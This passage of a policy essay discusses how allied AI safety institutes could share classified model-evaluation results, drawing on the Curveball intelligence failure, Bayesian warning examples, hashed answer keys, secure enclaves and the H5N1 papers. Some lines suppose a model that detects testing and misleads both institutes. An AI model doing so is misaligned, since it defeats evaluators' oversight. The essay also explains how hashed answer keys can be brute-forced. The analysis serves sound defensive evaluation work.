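Germany would not let American officers question Curveball about his claims, saying that he disliked Americans and would refuse to talk to them. Kundnani (2011), relying on a book by the reporter Bob Drogin, gives another motive: Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment, which alarmed the chancellor's intelligence chief because German companies had earlier been involved in chemical weapons production. If this account is right, Germany withheld access partly to avoid embarrassment. One American did meet Curveball in May 2000, to help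 find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The visitor noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

In October 2002 the American agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but about 100 of the reports came from Curveball, and three other people had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of the three a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. The Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

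Suppose each of 100 reports is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. If the reports were independent, together they would raise the story's probability from 10% to more than 99.9%. If they all repeat one man's account, they may deserve little more weight than a single report, which would raise it to about 11%. No analyst is known to have done this calculation, but describing the sources as "multiple" invited readers to treat them as independent.

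The Germans also had doubts that they would not state officially. A CIA division chief told the Commission that over lunch in the autumn of 2002, the German service's representative said he worried that Curveball was a fabricator, but warned that the service would deny this if pressed. The division chief passed the warning on but did not think it was very important, because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources. Like North in the example of the ten models, he did not know why his information mattered, because he did not know how heavily the assessment relied on Curveball.

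In December the Germans again refused access but agreed to let the Americans use the information publicly if they protected the source. The Germans refused to certify the information or hand over the original interview transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, heard none of it before he presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that the German officer who supervised the case was aghast.

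CIA officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. They asked how trucks could have driven in and out of a site where satellite pictures showed a six-foot wall in the way, and he could not explain it. The agencies withdrew all his reports. Investigators in Iraq had found no mobile weapons factories. Britain had also relied on a partner service's reporting on Iraqi production of biological agents, which an official review found "seriously flawed", according to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament.

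Earlier access might not have prevented the mistake. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but American analysts set the evidence aside because they thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The Commission blamed the failure mainly on strong assumptions about Iraq, which made the analysts too ready to believe a single source. By the time the CIA met Curveball, travel records had convinced most of the analysts that he was lying. The case is therefore strong evidence that secrecy about a source can hide how poorly supported an assessment is, but weaker evidence that one interview would have corrected the mistake.

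AI testing differs from the Curveball case in an important way, because anyone who has a model can test it, whereas only Curveball could be questioned about what he claimed to have seen. If South doubts North's score, it can test the model with its own questions without seeing any of North's. An ally with enough computers and skilled testers never has to depend on another government's word about an open-weight model.

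When the ally doesn't have the model, the comparison is much closer. AISI was in that position with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Even when South has the model, it learns less if it only reruns North's test. Repeating a test protects well against a dishonest or careless partner but poorly against an error that both partners share. A mistake in the answer key, for example, will produce the same wrong score twice. A model that can detect when it is being tested could also mislead both institutes, even if they ask very different questions.

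### Delay, unequal warning and distrust

The order in which results arrive can determine whether the final figure is useful, even though it doesn't change the figure. Suppose North finishes its test on the first day of the month, its officials need four weeks to approve disclosure, and the developer releases the model on the twentieth. Until the officials approve disclosure, both governments follow their rule correctly and do nothing. They reach 67% nine days after the release, which is too late to withdraw the model's weights if the developer has published them.

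Corrections can also arrive late. Suppose North later discovers that the model found the test's answers online, so the score is not evidence of the model's ability. North's ratio falls from six to one, and the combined chance from 67% to 25%. But if the correction is classified too, it may need its own disclosure decision, and South could continue its emergency measures for weeks after North has ended its own. The case of the Pentagon's fabricator shows that a correction can fail even inside one government. His agency issued a warning about him but did not attach it to his original report, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed.

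Unequal warning makes a joint decision harder. Suppose ten governments meet, and North and South have pooled their results but may not tell the other eight. North and South are at 67% and the others are at 10%, so the average is about 21%, and a vote on emergency measures would fail eight to two. The eight would be acting reasonably. North and South could go ahead alone, but hospitals in the other countries would remain unprotected, and an attacker who found it harder to break into North's hospitals might try theirs.

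*Safer together*, a post published shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, expressed hope that agreed procedures for sharing data, joint evaluations and emergency communication would make a rapid international response possible. But a procedure for sending urgent messages doesn't help if institutes aren't allowed to send the most important result. The post also warned that relying too much on one another could seriously harm the institutes, because diplomatic tensions might end their cooperation. That warning looks sound after the dispute over AISI's access in 2026.

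The recipient of a warning may not believe it. Suppose North's test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. North tells South that its result is six times as likely if the threat is real, but shows no evidence. South thinks there is a one-in-five chance that North would have given this warning whatever the test showed, perhaps to damage a foreign competitor of its own companies. South would then expect warnings about 68% of dangerous models (20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%) and 28% of harmless ones (20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%), so it would treat the warning as only about 2.4 times as likely if the threat is real.

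The warning is therefore only about 2.4 times more likely if the threat is real. Combined with South's own result, it puts the chance of a real threat at 45%, which is below South's threshold for acting, so South does nothing. If South trusted North completely, the chance would be 67%. In this example, a suspicion of just over 13% is enough to keep South below the threshold. A modest doubt matters this much because it nearly triples the number of warnings South would expect about harmless models.

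North may be tempted to overcome this doubt by sounding more certain. In the theory of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, if one rational person claims absolute certainty, the other must agree immediately, because the claim amounts to saying they have a proof. But a government that claims certainty from secret evidence is asking its ally to accept a proof the ally can't inspect. After Iraq, an ally has good reason to hesitate, particularly if it would suffer much of the harm from acting on a mistake.

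### Whether a small informed group would do better

Defenders of secrecy can reply that ten governments don't need to agree. A few cleared people from North and South could look at all the evidence, decide the same day and tell everyone else what to do. With both test files, they could see whether the results were independent, and they would not have to guess what "possibly" meant or wait for officials to approve disclosure to eight more countries. The secret would also be less likely to leak.

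For some threats this reply is convincing. If a model can break into hospital networks and attackers could have it within hours, it is better to decide today with two results than to wait for a wider group and decide next month with ten, because waiting would in effect mean deciding not to act.

But a small group may exclude an institute that has evidence against the threat. Suppose East has run its own test, and its result is three times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. Adding this result would cut the odds of danger from 18:9 to 6:9, and the probability from 67% to 40%. Without it, North and South would start emergency measures that the full evidence doesn't support. They also couldn't ask East whether it had such a result without hinting at why they wanted to know.

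The group may also leave out the people best able to judge the evidence. In September 2002, according to the WMD Commission, a foreign service reported that a senior Iraqi official had indicated that Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. A very small group of senior American officials, including the main author of the October assessment, saw the report, but most analysts did not. The Iraqi official later denied saying this. It is unclear whether the analysts would have spotted a problem, but they had no chance to look for one. An AI institute's testers could be left out in the same way if only ministers and intelligence chiefs saw the result.

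A quick decision also doesn't guarantee quick action. The group can decide within an hour that hospitals should disconnect certain systems, but hospital managers outside the group have to do it, and they may want to know why. If they suspect the order is an overreaction, they will discount it much as South discounted North's warning. The group saves time only if the people who must act trust it enough to act without an explanation.

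The case for a small group is therefore strongest for urgent steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking a developer to delay a release by three days. The group could use those days to bring in another institute before recommending anything more lasting. The case is weaker when the threat is a virus that an attacker would need months to make, because spending a week asking East for its result would do little harm and might prevent a serious mistake.

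## Ways to pass on a warning without the secret behind it

Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* offers a framework that an institute can use to decide what it can safely share when warning an ally. For any information that other institutes would find useful, the framework considers whether it might include something proprietary to a company, and whether a leak could help a rival's research or increase risks to national security, for example by aiding misuse. If both answers are no, the information is a "no brainer", and the British and American institutes should share it with the whole Network by default. If either answer is a clear yes, it is "high trust" information, which they should keep from the Network for now but might share with one trusted ally. The rest is a "gray area", where they decide case by case.

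Thurnherr counts testing standards and the software that runs the tests as "no brainers" to share. She puts pre-deployment test results in the high-trust tier until the developer releases the model, because a leak could help competitors and damage the developer's relationship with the institute. After the release, these results move to the gray area, along with later test results and detailed descriptions of test methods.

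Under Thurnherr's tiers, the institute should keep the model's score of 83 on the virology test from the Network the day before the model's release, but may consider sharing it the day after. By then the developer has less to lose, but other countries are in more danger because attackers can use the model too. The tiers therefore follow the developer's interests more closely than the ally's.

Thurnherr's categories are also too coarse for this finding. "Evaluation results" covers both a two-digit score and the transcripts behind it, whether the test is in virology or school mathematics. She acknowledges that later work should split the categories, since results on some topics may be much more sensitive than others. The table applies her two questions to separate parts of the virology file. The answers are not hers, and an official could dispute some of them.

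| Part of the file | Proprietary? | Would a leak help attackers or rivals? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline and rule for reading the score | No | No | No brainer |
| Score, before the model's release | Yes | Unclear | High trust |
| Score, after the release | No | Unclear | Gray area |
| Answer key and marked transcripts | Possibly | Yes | High trust |

An institute that splits the file can send every partner the baseline and the rule months in advance. If it later finds something alarming, it only needs permission to send a number, or even just a warning.

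### What a bare warning is worth

In the simplest warning, the sender names the model but gives no score, test or reason. The warning's value depends on how often the sender would give it about a harmless model. In the example of the two institutes, North's secret test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. After its own test, South puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 25%, and it would act at 50%. North may tell South only that it is worried.

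Suppose South thinks there is a one-in-eleven chance that North would give this one-sentence warning, which contains no secret detail, whatever the test showed. South then expects warnings about 64% of dangerous models and 18% of harmless ones, so a warning is 3.5 times likelier if the model is dangerous. The warning raises South's odds that the model is dangerous from 1:3 to 3.5:3, or from 25% to 54%, and South starts emergency measures that it would not otherwise have taken. North's full result, if South trusted it completely, would have raised the probability to 67%.

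South can warn North in return. If North has the same small doubt, South's warning is about 2.3 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't, which raises North's estimate of the threat from 40% to 61%. But South must base its warning only on its own test, because if it warns North in response to North's warning, North will count its own result twice.

A bare warning is less useful to a government that has no evidence of its own. North's warning would raise East's estimate from 10% to only 28%, and East would still do nothing. A warning is also weaker evidence if North gives warnings too freely. If South expected warnings about 36% of harmless models instead of 18%, its estimate would reach only 37%. North therefore has to agree with its allies beforehand on what will trigger a warning, and keep to that agreement even when a warning would be politically useful.

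Institutes could send more than this in several ways. Some are already in use, but mostly outside AI testing.

| Method | What the ally receives | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary written for release | A few sentences at a lower classification | Routine in intelligence work; no public example between AI institutes |
| Common severity scale | A level and a stated confidence | Proposal |
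| Shared tools and test designs | The means to build its own test | In use |
| Testing on the partner's secure premises | Its own tester's judgement | Used for reading secret papers; a proposal for AI tests |
| Hashed answer key | Questions, and a way to check answers | Proposal |
| Protected computing | A score | Pilots |
| Release conditions agreed in advance | The finding, without a new decision | Proposal for AI institutes; a related scheme exists in biology |

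### Summaries and severity scales

Intelligence agencies often add a short version of a secret report for a wider group of readers. They call it a tearline because it used to sit below a line where the reader could tear the page. The author removes from the full finding whatever would expose a source or help an attacker, then gets approval to release the rest at a lower classification. For the virology finding, a tearline might read: "A model due for release this month gives advice on laboratory work with a dangerous virus that is well above novice level. The testers had weakened its safeguards. This judgement rests on one new test, which no earlier warning has drawn on."

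The last sentence of that example keeps the reader from counting the same evidence twice. An author trying to hide the source may well cut it, which is the most damaging way a tearline can fail. A tearline can also be too vague to act on. If the classification guide makes the conclusion itself secret, the author can't move it below the line without the consent of the agency that controls the guide. Writing the tearline together with the secret report saves time, because officials can approve both at once.

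A severity scale shortens the message further. The institutes would first agree on a few levels and describe each by what an attacker could do. Level 2 might mean that a model saves an expert time, and level 3 that it lets a person with basic training complete a step that normally needs a specialist. The testers would compare their evidence with these descriptions and send the ally only a level and their confidence in it, such as "level 3, 80%". Thurnherr counts standards for estimating risk among the no brainers, so the institutes could agree on a scale without disclosing any result. She leaves the thresholds for action to each government.

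The scale fails if experts apply it differently, as Anthropic's outside chemists did when they scored Mythos 5.1. A stated confidence level is hard to use without knowing how likely the sender thought the threat was before seeing the new evidence. A warning would be more useful if it also gave the strength of that evidence, for example "this evidence is six times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not".

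### Helping the ally to test for itself

An institute can also share its testing tools and methods but withhold the questions. It gives the ally its software, the format and number of its questions, its marking rules and an outline of its elicitation methods. The ally's experts then write their own questions and get their own result.

The institutes already share some tools and tests that are not secret. The AI Security Institute says it released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open-source software in 2024. In June 2026 it also released parts of the research software behind its evaluations, a month after agreeing with Australia's institute to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. The AI Security Institute also says that participants in the Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents avoided secret test items altogether by using tasks from public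 benchmarks.

This approach is slow, and it helps only an ally that can obtain the model. In September 2026, AISI had plenty of software and skilled testers but no access to Mythos 5.1. The ally also needs subject experts, a need that is hardest to meet for nuclear weapons. If both institutes use the same faulty marking program, their results will share its errors and be less independent than they look.

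An ally without the model could send a tester to an institute that has it. The visitor would need a security clearance and the developer's permission, and would work on the host's approved computers. The visitor could read the transcripts and try some new questions, but would take home only a judgement. This could be very useful even if the visitor were allowed to say only "North's test is sound". If that removed South's doubt about North's honesty, North's bare warning would again be six times more likely if the threat was real than if it was not. South would then put the probability of a real threat at 67%, without anyone at home seeing a test question.

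Governments have used on-site review for secret documents, including the influenza papers described below. The AI Security Institute says the 2024 British and American partnership also covers shared access to models, but neither institute has publicly described such a test on the other's secure premises. The host decides which model version and files the visitor sees, so the visitor may approve a finding without seeing all the evidence. The visitor also can't discuss a doubtful answer with colleagues at home. The host can see any secret questions the visitor brings, unless its computers are set up to keep the questions hidden from their operators.

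### Answer keys that nobody can read

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing a dangerous test without its answers, using a method from password storage. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the text. A website can therefore store only the hash of a password and check each login against it.

Experts write questions and answers on a dangerous subject. Each expert hashes the answers and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they feel sure about and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered with matching hashes. This checks the quality of the test without showing the auditor any answers. The auditor then publishes the questions with the hashes. An ally puts the questions to a model,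 hashes its answers and counts how many match the published hashes.

An answer has to match the key exactly, because changing a single letter produces an entirely different hash. The method therefore suits questions with one standard answer, such as the name of a chemical. It can't be used to mark a laboratory protocol, which experts judge on many points. Much of AISI's biological testing uses open-ended questions or protocols, so a hashed key could replace only part of it.

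Short answers are the main weakness, because an attacker can hash every likely answer and look for a match. Bricman slows this down by choosing a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. He also mixes each question into the hash of its answer, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes and use it for every question. But an attacker with one core could still find the answer to a yes-or-no question in two minutes, or a whole number from 1 to 100 in less than two hours. Checking a list of 10,000 chemicals would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand cores.

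An attacker can use the model under test to find the answers faster. A model that rarely gives the right answer first may still give it somewhere in its first hundred attempts, and the attacker then needs to check only those hundred. Bricman accepts this because he wants only to make the answers hard to find, and he notes that a model that comes that close already has part of the knowledge.

The questions remain readable, so they can still draw attackers to a subject. Bricman considers diluting them with harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without getting any of those right, or 10% by getting only those right. An institute could reduce the risk of attracting attackers by sending the hashed test only to allies. The method doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score, so each ally would have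 to run the test itself, which again requires access to the model.

### Computing that returns only a score

A model and the questions used to test it can both stay secret if the test runs on a neutral computer. *TRUCE* (2024) compares two ways of arranging this. In the first, the model's owner and the questions' owner hand everything to a third party they both trust, which is simple but lets the third party see both secrets. In the second, protected hardware replaces the third party. This is a processor that isolates its work and encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read the data. Each owner sends in an encrypted copy, the hardware decrypts both and runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out.

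The hardware can also produce a signed record of which software it ran, called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) presents a prototype that tests the open-weight model Llama 3.1 this way and publishes the signed result. The signature would be as useful to allies as the secrecy. If North's score came with one, South could check that North had not invented it, but not that the questions were good or the testers had tried hard enough.

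In 2024, staff from AISI and Anthropic tried the method using an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a researcher wrote the test program using made-up copies of the model and data, both sides read and approved the program, and the protected computer then ran it on the stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even with everyone on the same call.

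The first use with real secrets came two years later. Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that outside testers had evaluated one of its Gemini models with confidential questions. The nonprofit OpenMined wrote the software, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the testers as Singapore's institute and AVERI, and the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. The testers therefore had the protection that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* had found lacking. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has also begun to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides.

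The Singapore pilot is good evidence that a government institute can test a company's model without either side exposing its secrets, but weaker evidence that this would work in a crisis. Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale, and a developer might hesitate much longer over an unreleased flagship. Trask and colleagues warned that large models need clusters of processors, whose timing and communication could leak information about the model. They added that their 2024 trial left the model's design visible. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever verifies its signatures, which for many allies would be American companies.

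If the computer returns only a score, the testers can't tell whether the model refused to answer, found a flaw in the marking or noticed that it was being tested. They could ask for a few extra figures, such as the number of refusals, but each one may reveal a little more about the questions or the model. The method also doesn't change secrecy law, so a score from protected hardware may still be classified, and North would need permission to send it.

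### Conditions agreed before a crisis

North could obtain that permission before the test. The developer and the agencies that own the secrets would agree which kinds of result may go to which allies, in what form and under what conditions. They might decide that if a model scores above 80 on the virology test, AISI and the Japanese institute may receive its severity level within a day. When a result met the condition, the institute would send the message without asking anyone again.

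Advance approval mainly saves time. In the earlier example, South got the result nine days after the model's release because North waited four weeks for approval. With approval in advance, South could get the result 18 days before the release, when the developer could still delay it.

However, officials can't foresee every result, and a list written for viruses and software flaws might not cover a model that helps with something nobody had thought to test. Developers may also refuse to approve recipients that regulate them, such as the EU AI Office. The agreement should cover corrections as well, or an ally could receive a false alarm in a day and the retraction a month later. A government can still withdraw its consent when it matters most, and after the 2026 dispute over AISI's access, an ally would be unwise to treat any such promise as certain.

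No AI institute has publicly announced an agreement of this kind. The experience of influenza researchers suggests that one would be hard to improvise.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

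The board unanimously advised them to publish the general conclusion and leave out the methods and mutations. On 20 December 2011, the government said it was working on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need, according to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). This amounted to a public tearline, with a restricted channel for the details. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, on condition that the government built the channel.

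Nobody had built a system for sharing such details, though the need for one was already known. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that John Steinbruner, a security scholar, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under strict security, they read both the full and the shortened papers. They couldn't settle who would get the details, who would decide, or how to keep them secret once laboratories around the world had them. They noted that a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what the shortened versions left out, because the methods were not new. They concluded that restricted access was not viable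 for these two papers, since public health agencies needed the information urgently.

Export law was another obstacle. The United States exempts basic research from its export controls only if the researchers share it openly. The scientists lost the exemption when they agreed to withhold the details, so they could no longer freely send them to the foreign colleagues the channel was meant for. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that when the board met again in March, its foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special American and Dutch licences, on printed copies that they had to return. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials told the board that it would not be possible to share the details with only some people.

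The board then reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The lack of a channel was one reason. The researchers had also clarified their results, and the majority now believed that nobody could readily misuse them. The members also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding health information, just after governments had agreed, following years of negotiation, to share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. But one member told CTV News that the board would have preferred to keep the details out and had concluded that this wasn't feasible.

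Some of the dissenters thought the process was unfair. In a leaked letter, the flu expert Michael Osterholm called the information presented at the meeting one-sided. He complained that the board had heard how the mutations could help surveillance but had not been briefed on whether existing surveillance could detect them in time. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term.

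The US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*, and granted him one. Both papers appeared that year. Four years after the dispute, Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, defended licensing as an orderly way to decide who may see withheld details. She still described an international body to control such access as a proposal.

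The H5N1 case supports the simpler methods. The general warning that the virus could evolve to spread between mammals reached every government in December 2011 without a dedicated channel. The plan failed only over the details, which laboratories needed to recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. An ally deciding whether to prepare its hospitals for a dangerous AI model often needs much less detail.

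Scientists expect to publish, so when officials could not arrange selective sharing, the papers came out in full. A classified AI test result, however, stays secret unless someone approves its release, so without a channel for sharing it, the ally would probably receive nothing.

A channel of the kind promised in 2011 appeared in 2025, for a different paper. Microsoft researchers had found that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they worked in confidence with those companies and others for ten months to repair the screening. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* first rejected the paper because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, in which a nonprofit called IBBIS holds the data and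 code in tiers according to their danger. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

Microsoft and IBBIS also agreed in advance on how to release the material once the risk subsides and who would take it over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. They had time to make these arrangements because the companies had already repaired their screening. Having a committee review each request works for a researcher who can wait for an answer, but an ally facing a model that goes on sale next week would need to have been approved beforehand.
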